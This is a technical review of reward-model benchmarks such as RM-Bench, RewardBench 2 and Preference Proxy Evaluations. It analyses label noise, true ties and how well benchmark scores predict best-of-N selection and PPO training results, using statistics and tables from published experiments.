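General-purpose language models have also caught up. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, simply asked to judge the responses, scored 89.8 percent on RM-Bench and 80.8 percent on JudgeBench. GPT-4o had scored 73.1 and 59.8 percent. The best Skywork model averaged 83.4 percent across JudgeBench's four subjects. Weighting the subjects by their number of pairs, as Tan and colleagues do, gives 81.7 percent, up from 64.3 percent for the best reward model in 2024.

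Progress is uneven across subjects. In October 2026, the stronger of the two main models that Su and colleagues trained scored 92.0 percent on RM-Bench's safety items and 91.3 percent on math, but only 60.6 percent on code. The best Skywork model ranks code pairs much more accurately. Its overall score is 96.0 percent, and because RM-Bench averages four subjects, it must have scored at least 84 percent on code.

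### Natural errors are harder to detect

Errors inserted on purpose may be a poor substitute for the mistakes a policy makes on its own during training. Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds of error while building the factuality section of RewardBench 2. They collected ordinary responses from a range of models, along with responses from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. They then tested three sets of rejected responses: natural only, induced errors only, and a mixture. The natural errors were the hardest for reward models.

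One possible reason is that a model told to make a mistake writes something that conflicts with what it has learned. A reward model built on a similar language model has probably learned the same facts and can detect the conflict. A natural mistake more often reflects a gap or misconception that both models share. Instructed responses may also have an odd tone that makes them easier to detect.

Some of the difference could come from the labels. A response probably contains an error if the model was told to make one. For natural responses, Malik and colleagues had only the judgment of other models. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate from each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30 percent of items on which the two models disagreed. This probably removed many wrong labels, but also some of the closest comparisons.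 Any wrong labels that remained among the natural errors would make reward models look less accurate than they are.

Accuracy on inserted errors probably overstates how well a reward model will catch a policy's own mistakes. All of RM-Bench's chat pairs use inserted errors, while its wrong math and code solutions are natural failures. The final factuality section in RewardBench 2 uses both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

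The same experiment weakens the case for taking all responses from one model. Malik and colleagues built some versions of the section with four responses from the same model and others with responses drawn at random from nine models. The versions showed no clear difference in difficulty, and their scores were highly correlated (above 0.85). Authorship matters most when one model writes all the better responses and another writes all the worse ones, as in AlpacaEval Easy. When any model can write either kind, style is less useful for predicting the label. Malik and colleagues still used one model per item for the section on precise instructions, to keep the general quality of the responses equal.

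### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a reward model identifies the better response with true accuracy $a$, and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong. It gets credit when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. A reward model that is right nine times out of ten appears to be right less than three times out of four. Subtracting the formula for one model from that for another shows what happens to the gap between them:

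$$A_1 - A_2 = (1-2e)(a_1 - a_2)$$

| Share of wrong labels | Measured score, true accuracy 90% | Measured score, true accuracy 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 20% | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| 40% | 58% | 56% | 2 points |

Random label errors make a set look harder and its results less informative. A low score on subtle pairs may mean that the reward model misses small differences, that the labels are poor, or both. The errors don't change the order of the models on average, but they make it easier for chance to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

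Independence is a strong assumption for close pairs, because the cases that confuse a reward model may also confuse whoever labels them. With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, measured accuracy can range from 70 percent, if none of the model's mistakes fall on wrong labels, to 90 percent, if all of them do. Such label errors can change the ranking, because they raise the measured accuracy of models that make the same mistakes as the labeller.

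*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found signs of this in public benchmarks. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The audit used it to flag suspicious labels, including one on an RM-Bench chat item where the answer labelled correct is plainly wrong. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. One leading reward model matched 78 percent of the wrong labels, while its peers matched 38 percent. The audit suggests that this model was trained on the benchmark data or tuned too closely to it. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels were wrong, those extra matches would raise the model's score by 4 points relative to its peers.

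Wrong labels also lower the score a perfect reward model would get. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, it would score $1-e$, or 95 percent on a set with 5 percent wrong labels. Scores above 95 percent on RM-Bench therefore mean either that fewer than 5 percent of its labels are wrong or that some models have learned to match the wrong ones.

### Who can label a close pair?

Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers can't reliably judge difficult answers under time pressure and may pick the longer or more plausible one. They base this on the difficulty of the tasks, not on a measured rate of disagreement between people. If they are right, human agreement alone can't establish that a label is correct, because people can make the same mistake.

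Liu, Zeng and colleagues provide indirect evidence about human labels. They had the same annotators check training pairs under three conditions and measured how much the resulting reward models improved on a starting score of 71.0. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points when they also had notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they followed a full procedure that also included search engines and AI assistants. Separately, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. People seem to label much better when they can look up facts and run code, though the experiment concerned training data and did not measure label accuracy directly.

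Strong AI models also disagree about doubtful labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and flagged 450 as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of these to be mislabeled. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the flagged pairs, and any two of the three models agreed on only 60 to 68 percent of them. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before calling a label wrong. They would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs, since the flagged pairs were selected as doubtful, but they are likely to disagree about near-tied pairs too.

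### True ties and the Ties subset

More careful labelling can help with near-tied pairs but not with true ties. If a share $t$ of pairs are true ties with arbitrary labels, a reward model will get half of them right on average, whatever its ability:

$$A = (1-t)a + \frac{t}{2}$$

This equals the earlier formula with $e = t/2$. A set in which 40 percent of pairs are true ties therefore loses as much information as one in which 20 percent of labels are wrong. Benchmark builders who look for closer pairs risk collecting more true ties.

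The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, the source of the rainbow example, has 102 prompts, and its score combines two conditions. Let $C$ be the correct answers to a prompt and $W$ the wrong ones. The first condition is that every correct answer outscores every wrong one:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) > \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

The other is that the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Measuring that margin from the lowest correct score to the highest wrong score gives

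$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Here are invented scores from two reward models for the request "Name a colour of the rainbow":

| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | yes | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet | yes | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Pink | no | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brown | no | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both models score all the correct answers above the wrong ones, so they have the same ordinary accuracy. Model A has a margin of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6, so it meets both conditions. Model B has a margin of 0.5 and a spread of 3.0, so it fails the second. Its scores imply a 95 percent chance that a person prefers "red" to "violet". A policy trained with Model B would gain only 0.5 in reward by switching from "pink" to "violet" but 3.0 by switching from "violet" to "red", so it might learn to answer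 "red" every time. Malik and colleagues want the reward for being correct to outweigh any pressure towards a single answer.

A reward model that is better at detecting subtle errors does not necessarily score higher on the Ties subset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5 percent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while the older and larger Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 42.1 percent. On Ties, the two models scored 81.2 and 81.8 percent, respectively.

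## Do sets of subtle pairs predict training results better?

Liu and colleagues claim that RM-Bench scores track the quality of trained policies more closely than RewardBench scores do, but they tested only four reward models, which is too few to tell. Two other experiments were larger. In one, people compared nine policies, each trained with a different reward model. In the other, which compared 16 ways of building a math test, prediction improved most when the chosen and rejected solutions had a similar form and when the wrong ones came from several models. Neither experiment shows that a test predicts better when the two responses are closer in quality.

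### RM-Bench and four PPO-trained policies

Liu and colleagues took their four reward models from Tulu 2.5. Each reward model was trained on a different public preference dataset, cut to 60,000 examples. Each also had a matching policy, trained with PPO from the same 13-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings. Liu and colleagues tested the policies on math, code and safety, and compared the results with the reward models' scores in the same subjects.

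They report Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Four reward models in three subjects give 12 data points, and 12 points do roughly reproduce both of the published p-values. A standard formula then gives a 95 percent interval for each correlation:

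$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big), \qquad n = 12$$

| Benchmark | $r$ | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.55 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| RewardBench | 0.21 | 0.51 | −0.41 to 0.70 |

The intervals overlap across most of their range. RM-Bench may be the better predictor, but these results are also compatible with no difference or a small advantage for RewardBench. An experiment that measured each correlation on a separate group of reward models would need about 100 models per group to detect a true difference between correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 four times out of five.

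Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 12 points are not independent. Each reward model contributes three of them, and a reward model that produces a good policy in one subject may well do so in another. If each reward model counted only once, the interval for RM-Bench would run from −0.87 to 0.99.

Liu and colleagues also chose which RM-Bench score to use in each subject, taking accuracy on the hard comparisons for math and safety, and on the normal, same-style ones for code. Their reason is that models write code answers in a consistent style, mostly Markdown. This is plausible, but choosing among three kinds of accuracy in each of three subjects allows 27 combinations, and some would give a higher correlation than others by chance.

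The same four policies support a narrower claim about style. Policies trained with reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons lost less of their score when a chat benchmark corrected for length and formatting. A second chat benchmark, which corrects only for length, showed a similar pattern. RM-Bench scores also rose with the gains from best-of-N selection in math and code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may not hold for policies with other starting models, training methods or settings.

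### Nine policies ranked by human votes

Frick and colleagues ran a larger experiment to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One half of the benchmark, based on Chatbot Arena, has 16,038 votes on responses by 20 leading models. The other half has 2,555 questions on general knowledge, science, math, coding and following precise instructions. These questions are divided among four models, and each comes with right and wrong answers from a single model. Frick and colleagues generally dropped questions that the model answered correctly less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time, which removed those that were too easy and some on which the few correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

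To see which scores predict training results, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparison pairs. The starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all of them. For each reward model, the top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the training runs differed only in how the reward models ranked the policy's own responses.

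Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies over six days in September 2024. The votes give each policy an Arena score, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The table shows these scores next to the reward models' accuracy.

| Reward model | All human votes | Votes on similar responses | Right and wrong answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 69% | 1216 |
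| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 64.3% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60.8% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 60.0% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 62.8% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 55.9% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 59.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.7% | 61% | 1172 |
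| **Correlation with Arena score** | **0.71** | **0.70** | **0.60** | |

The choice of reward model made a real but modest difference. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means it would win about 56 percent of votes between the two. The starting policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

The column for similar responses comes closest to testing near-tied pairs in this experiment. Reward models were slightly less accurate on these pairs in most cases, but the pairs predicted the Arena scores no better than the full set of votes did. With only nine policies, a moderate advantage in either direction could go unnoticed.

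Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena results, with a 95 percent interval, based on nine policies, of 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and subject areas, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be higher than its true value.

Pairs from a single model predicted training results somewhat less well than human votes did, although they offer fewer clues about authorship. This is probably because people also judged the trained policies, and people do not vote on correctness alone. Always choosing the longer response matches 59.8 percent of the human votes, more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does, but picks the right response in only 46 percent of the right-and-wrong pairs. If voters tend to like long responses, a test that also rewards length may predict their votes well. When Frick and colleagues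 corrected the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlation with the human-vote set fell slightly, while the correlation with the right-and-wrong set did not change. The best test pairs therefore depend partly on whether a developer wants a policy that people vote for or one that answers correctly.

How a benchmark summarizes its pairs also matters. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 Chatbot Arena models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models. But it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it did no better than the starting policy. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their announcement of the benchmark, that accuracy suits reward models used for training, which must rank individual responses, while rank correlation suits judges that compare whole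 models.

#### The negative correlation for RewardBench

Across the same nine policies, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. A developer who picked the reward model with the higher RewardBench score would have tended to get the worse policy.

This result applies to reward models near the top of the leaderboard, because Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent models with high RewardBench scores. Selecting on a score narrows its range and weakens its correlation with anything else, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. RewardBench could still separate good reward models from poor ones, but its ranking didn't help distinguish among the leaders, which is the choice developers usually face.

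DPO may also hide some differences between reward models. Each reward model scored a fixed batch of responses, so the policy could not search for new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that PPO, which does allow this, may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Sixteen ways to build a math test

Kim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of pair designs. They used the same 500 math problems and varied who wrote the chosen and rejected solutions, how many solutions each item contained, and how they scored the items. They tested 14 reward models. Nine score a whole solution, and five are process reward models, which score each step. To get one score per solution from the process reward models, they took the geometric mean of the step scores.

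They used two policies, the math-specialized MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct. They judged the 16 designs by how well each one predicted a measure they call the degree of overoptimization, written $\gamma$.

#### How the overoptimization measure works

The policy writes 1,024 solutions to each problem. A reward model picks the best of the first $N$, and the researchers record the average true reward of its picks as $N$ grows. Larger values of $N$ mean stronger optimization, which they express as

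$$x = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

This is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N selection and ordinary sampling. It is 0 for $N=1$ and about 2.4 for $N=1{,}024$. They then fit a curve of the form $R(x) = x(\alpha - \beta x)$, which starts at 0 and can turn downwards if stronger optimization stops helping. With $f$ as the curve for an ideal judge, $g$ as the curve for the reward model under test, and $k$ as the largest value of $x$, the measure is

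$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

$\gamma$ is 0 for a reward model that picks as well as the ideal judge and 1 for one whose picks are no better than random solutions.

For example, suppose that perfect selection raises accuracy along $f(x) = x(0.40 - 0.08x)$, while the reward model's picks follow $g(x) = x(0.20 - 0.05x)$. Up to $x = 2.4$, the areas under the two curves are 0.783 and 0.346, so $\gamma = (0.783 - 0.346)/0.783 = 0.56$. The reward model misses 56 percent of the possible gain. Its curve peaks at $x = 2$, or about 150 solutions. Choosing from more solutions than that lowers accuracy.

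Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ with two ideal judges. The oracle judge counts a solution as good if its final answer is correct. The gold judge uses the scores of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, the reward model that was best at picking from 64 solutions. This model has a gold $\gamma$ of 0 by definition, but its oracle $\gamma$ with the MetaMATH policy is 0.416, so even the best of the 14 reward models missed about two-fifths of the possible gain. The worst had a $\gamma$ of 0.994 with both judges.

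Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so a small evaluation set that predicted it would be useful. The measure correlated strongly with accuracy after best-of-64 selection, as one would expect of a measure built from best-of-N selection. It also correlated well with accuracy after PPO, with $r^2$ above 0.7. (The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for.)

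#### Results for the main designs

The table gives $r^2$ between reward models' scores on ten of the designs and their $\gamma$ with the MetaMATH policy. "Rewritten" means that GPT-4o turned the human solution into its own step-by-step solution. "Several models" means a random draw from a pool of language models. In the third column from the right, "all" counts an item as correct only if every chosen solution outscores every rejected one, while "average" is the share of individual comparisons the reward model gets right.

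| Chosen | Rejected | Scoring | $r^2$ (gold) | $r^2$ (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 before RLHF | one pair | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Human | 1 from several models | one pair | 0.224 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten | GPT-4 before RLHF | one pair | 0.145 | 0.179 |
| Rewritten | 1 from several models | one pair | 0.720 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten | 1 by GPT-4o, in 3 styles | all | 0.143 | 0.214 |
| Rewritten | 3 from several models | all | 0.838 | 0.915 |
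| 1 by GPT-4o, in 3 styles | 1 by GPT-4o, in 3 styles | average | 0.329 | 0.408 |
| 1 by GPT-4o, in 3 styles | 3 from several models | average | 0.620 | 0.678 |
| 3 from several models | 3 from several models | all | 0.877 | 0.943 |
| 3 from several models | 3 from several models | average | 0.783 | 0.892 |

The top row is RewardBench's own design for math, and its scores barely predict $\gamma$. The row where GPT-4o wrote both solutions, each in three styles, reproduces RM-Bench. Its scores predict $\gamma$ better than RewardBench's but much worse than those of the designs that use several models.

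Fourteen reward models are enough to establish the largest of these differences. For the oracle version, the 95 percent interval for $r^2$ ends at 0.42 for RewardBench and starts at 0.52 for the design that compares one rewritten solution with one from several models. The intervals for the RM-Bench copy and the design just below it overlap widely, so the advantage of replacing the copy's rejected solutions is less certain. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a similar pattern across designs.

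#### Matching the form of the solutions

Replacing the human solutions with rewritten ones, while keeping the rejected solutions the same, shows how much the form of the chosen solution matters. The change raised $r^2$ for the oracle version every time:

| Rejected solutions from | Human chosen solution | Rewritten chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.032 | 0.179 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.117 | 0.497 |
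| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.285 | 0.683 |
| Several models | 0.252 | 0.820 |

A reward model from OpenAssistant scored 95.1 percent when the chosen solutions were written by humans and the rejected ones came from GPT-4 before RLHF. Its score fell to 20.2 percent when GPT-4o rewrote the chosen solutions, even though they still reached the right answers and the rejected solutions stayed the same. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a length bias. This reward model was the worst of the 14 at picking correct solutions, so its high score on the original pairs was misleading.

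Rewriting the chosen solutions was not enough when the rejected ones came from GPT-4 before RLHF, because their lengths still differed noticeably. The reward model GRM-Gemma-2B scored 98.4 percent on these pairs but only 32.4 percent on pairs whose wrong solutions came from Gemma 2 27B. It would top a leaderboard based on the first set, yet it did much worse than random guessing on the second.

Perfect matching does not seem necessary. The design with an $r^2$ of 0.820 predicted $\gamma$ well even though GPT-4o wrote every chosen solution and only 3.2 percent of the rejected ones, which could have let a reward model score higher by recognizing GPT-4o's style.

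#### Drawing wrong solutions from several models

Kim and colleagues compared one rewritten solution with one wrong solution, and tried four models separately as the source of the wrong solutions. The $r^2$ for the oracle version was 0.497 with Gemma 2 27B, 0.683 with Qwen1.5 7B, 0.703 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.752 with Mixtral 8x7B. Drawing the wrong solutions from several models gave 0.820, and a second random draw gave 0.819. A benchmark builder who relies on one model therefore risks picking one that gives a low $r^2$, while a mixture gives a steadier result.

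The effect looks much larger in designs with three wrong solutions. Three solutions from several models gave 0.915, while one GPT-4o solution in three styles gave only 0.214. But these designs differ in both the number of models and the variety of mistakes, since restyling repeats one mistake and different models usually make different ones. Testing three different wrong solutions from one model would separate the effects of these two factors, but none of the 16 designs does this.

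Restyled solutions differ in length, which might have spoiled the comparisons between styles and limited the RM-Bench copy's $r^2$. Kim and colleagues ruled out this explanation by rescoring the copy using only comparisons within the same style, which reduced its $r^2$ from 0.408 to 0.340.

#### Adding more comparisons

Using more wrong solutions also improves prediction. With a rewritten chosen solution and "all" scoring, which requires the correct solution to win every comparison, $r^2$ for the oracle version rose from 0.820 with one wrong solution to 0.915 with three and 0.936 with nine. Most of that gain comes from the scoring rule. When Kim and colleagues averaged the nine comparisons instead, $r^2$ was 0.854, so the extra comparisons added 0.034 and the stricter rule added another 0.082.

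The stricter rule resembles best-of-N selection, in which one overrated wrong solution can spoil the result. Since $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N selection, a strict test has a built-in advantage in predicting it.

Matching the form made the biggest difference, at least when the wrong solutions came from several models, where it added 0.568. But drawing wrong solutions from several models had little effect while the chosen solutions were human, and matching the form had little effect while the wrong solutions came from GPT-4 before RLHF.

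#### Accuracy after PPO

Kim and colleagues could afford PPO with only ten of the reward models for the MetaMATH policy and nine for the Llama policy. Their published scores give these values of $r^2$ between test scores and the policies' accuracy on the 500 problems:

| Design | MetaMATH policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: human against GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Copy of RM-Bench | 0.40 | 0.49 |
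| Rewritten against 1 from several models | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Rewritten against 3 from several models, "all" | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 3 against 3 from several models, "all" | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3 against 3 from several models, "average" | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The designs rank in roughly the same order as for $\gamma$, with RewardBench last and those that use several models ahead of RM-Bench. For the MetaMATH policy, one well-matched pair per problem predicted PPO results about as well as three rejected solutions did, so most of the improvement over RewardBench did not require extra comparisons.

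The last two rows use the same solutions. The "all" rule predicts $\gamma$ best (for the MetaMATH policy, 0.943 against 0.892), but the "average" rule predicts PPO results better. Kim and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. They recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark but not designing the benchmark to match it as closely as possible.

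A simpler explanation is that best-of-N selection uses only the top response, while PPO uses every score, so a test that fits one need not fit the other. The difference may also be due to chance. With ten policies, the 95 percent intervals for the two values of $r^2$ overlap widely, running from 0.26 to 0.94 and from 0.44 to 0.96. The difference is in the same direction for the Llama policy, but seven of its nine reward models are the same as before. The accuracies to be predicted are also close together, ranging from 26.0 to 30.2 percent across the ten MetaMATH policies, a difference of 21 problems out of 500.

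### Similar form and subtle errors

Kim and colleagues varied how similar the solutions looked, but in every design the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one was wrong. They did not vary the size of the mistake, which could range from a single slip in the last line to a misunderstanding of the whole problem. Their results therefore support removing differences in length and layout that are unrelated to correctness, but they don't show whether near-tied pairs predict training results better than pairs with an obvious error.

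The RM-Bench copy comes closest to testing subtle pairs, since the same model wrote both solutions in the same styles. Replacing its rejected solutions with ones from several models raised $r^2$ from 0.408 to 0.678, even though the pairs then matched less closely. This is some evidence that the closest pairs don't make the best test, but the new solutions also contained a wider range of mistakes, which may explain the increase.

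Another limitation is that Kim and colleagues built the test pairs from the same 500 problems on which they measured $\gamma$ and the PPO results. A reward model that happens to handle these problems well would do well on both the test pairs and those measures, which probably raises all the correlations. This overlap should not favor one design over another, since all 16 used the same problems.

### Checks in code and safety

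To test whether the lessons from math apply to code and safety, Kim and colleagues built a set for each domain, with three chosen and three rejected responses from several models for each prompt. They compared these sets with RewardBench and RM-Bench, using nine reward models and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy. They measured response quality after best-of-16 selection, using prompts from different datasets than the test pairs. This removes the overlap that weakens the math results.

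In code, the new set correlated more strongly with the outcome than either existing benchmark did. The safety results are harder to interpret. The new set's rank correlation was above 0.6, but with nine reward models that could be chance, and its $r^2$ was not statistically significant. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome, so reward models that scored higher tended to select worse responses. The outcome was also noisy, because it was measured on 200 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each response was a refusal.

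The safety set also departs from the principle behind the math results. To get enough harmful responses, Kim and colleagues added four weaker models to the pool. Two of them, Mistral 7B and Dolphin 2.0, wrote 47 percent of the rejected responses but only 25 percent of the chosen ones, so authorship again partly predicts the label. Both checks used best-of-N selection, so the only evidence that these designs predict PPO results comes from math.

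## Why do benchmark scores predict best-of-N selection better than reinforcement learning?

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with the results of best-of-N selection and PPO. The scores closely tracked best-of-N results, but above a moderate level they predicted almost nothing about PPO results. Reward models that matched the policy all trained it about equally well, so there was little difference for the scores to predict. Reward models built on a different model from the policy scored highest on the benchmark but trained some of the worst policies.

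### 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses

For the best-of-N experiment, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests of math, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the same 16 responses, and the researchers graded the highest-scoring one as if it were Tulu's only answer.

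The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87. With 113 reward models, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91, though it is somewhat too narrow because some of the models differ only in their training settings. The factuality section of the benchmark was the best single predictor, and the math section predicted math and coding results especially well.

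The figure was so high partly because the reward models ranged from very poor to excellent and the researchers had deliberately chosen a weak policy. With stronger policies, results on the seven tests stopped correlating even with one another.

*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, compared RewardBench 2 scores with how closely the selected responses resembled those of real counsellors. Across four policies, the rank correlation was 0.63, with a p-value of 0.067, so the result offers only weak support.

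### 17 PPO runs from the same policy

The PPO experiment started from the same Tulu model and used 17 reward models. Malik and colleagues averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests and reported the best checkpoint (a copy saved during training). The starting policy scored 54.1. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained on the same preference data as most of the reward models, scored 60.3.

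| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data include the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, with preferences flipped on purpose | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

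The nine reward models in the top row started from the same model as the policy and were trained on the same prompts. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them score within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, the second lowest of the nine.

A very low benchmark score was still useful for spotting reward models that would produce poor policies. The three reward models with flipped preferences produced policies scoring 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, the same order as the reward models' benchmark scores.

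A very high score on RewardBench 2 did not guarantee a large gain from PPO. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest score, 72.6, was also the best at selecting among 16 responses, but PPO with that model raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a reward model with flipped preferences, which scored 22.1 on the benchmark, raised the policy's score to 54.2.

### The effect of a different base model

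Seven of the reward models share a learning rate and number of training passes, so they can be compared directly. Where two have identical listed settings, the table gives their average.

| Base model | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.5 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
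| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Switching the reward model's base from Tulu to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same training data, improved the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result but lowered the PPO result by about 3.5 points with Tulu data and 5 points with both datasets. The two base models are closely related, since Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each made theirs by further training Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues included only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so they could not test more distant families.

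Switching the training data from Tulu to Skywork raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6 points but lowered PPO results by 1.4 points and best-of-16 results by about 4. For these reward models, the benchmark predicted neither result well.

*Chasing the Tail* reports a related effect of the reward model's training data. After GRPO, the policy had a win rate of 26.8 percent when the reward model was trained on the policy's own responses, and 22.4 percent when it was trained on Gemini's. Combining the two kinds of response gave the highest win rate, 30.7 percent, but no improvement on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

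Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They do not report runs with a stronger penalty, which might have narrowed the gap if these reward models simply give scores on a larger scale. They tested only one starting policy and one alternative base model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A reward model from a different lineage can sometimes still improve a policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR-7B, a reward model with its own pre-training procedure, which improved a Llama 3.1 policy by an average of 9.0 percent through PPO. However, POLAR compares each response with a reference answer, so it has information that ordinary reward models lack.

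### Did PPO results vary too little to predict?

A simpler explanation for the weak link with PPO is that the PPO results were nearly all the same. No test can predict differences that are mostly noise. The published scores allow a check, because the same 17 reward models have both a best-of-16 and a PPO result. These are the correlations of each with RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
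|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| The 12 that match the policy, including the 3 with flipped preferences | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The 9 that match the policy, without the flipped ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| The 14 without flipped preferences, matched or not | 0.65 | −0.72 |

Lack of variation does explain the third row. Two of the nine matched reward models have the same listed settings, so they probably differ only in random seed, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the whole group's range. The correlation of −0.26 has a 95 percent interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so it is compatible with anything from a strong negative to a moderate positive relationship. The best-of-16 correlation for this group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it falls from 0.71 to 0.35 when the lowest-scoring of the nine models is removed.

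Scoring each PPO run by its best checkpoint may have further reduced the variation in results, because it hides the difference between a policy that improves steadily and one that peaks early and then gets worse.

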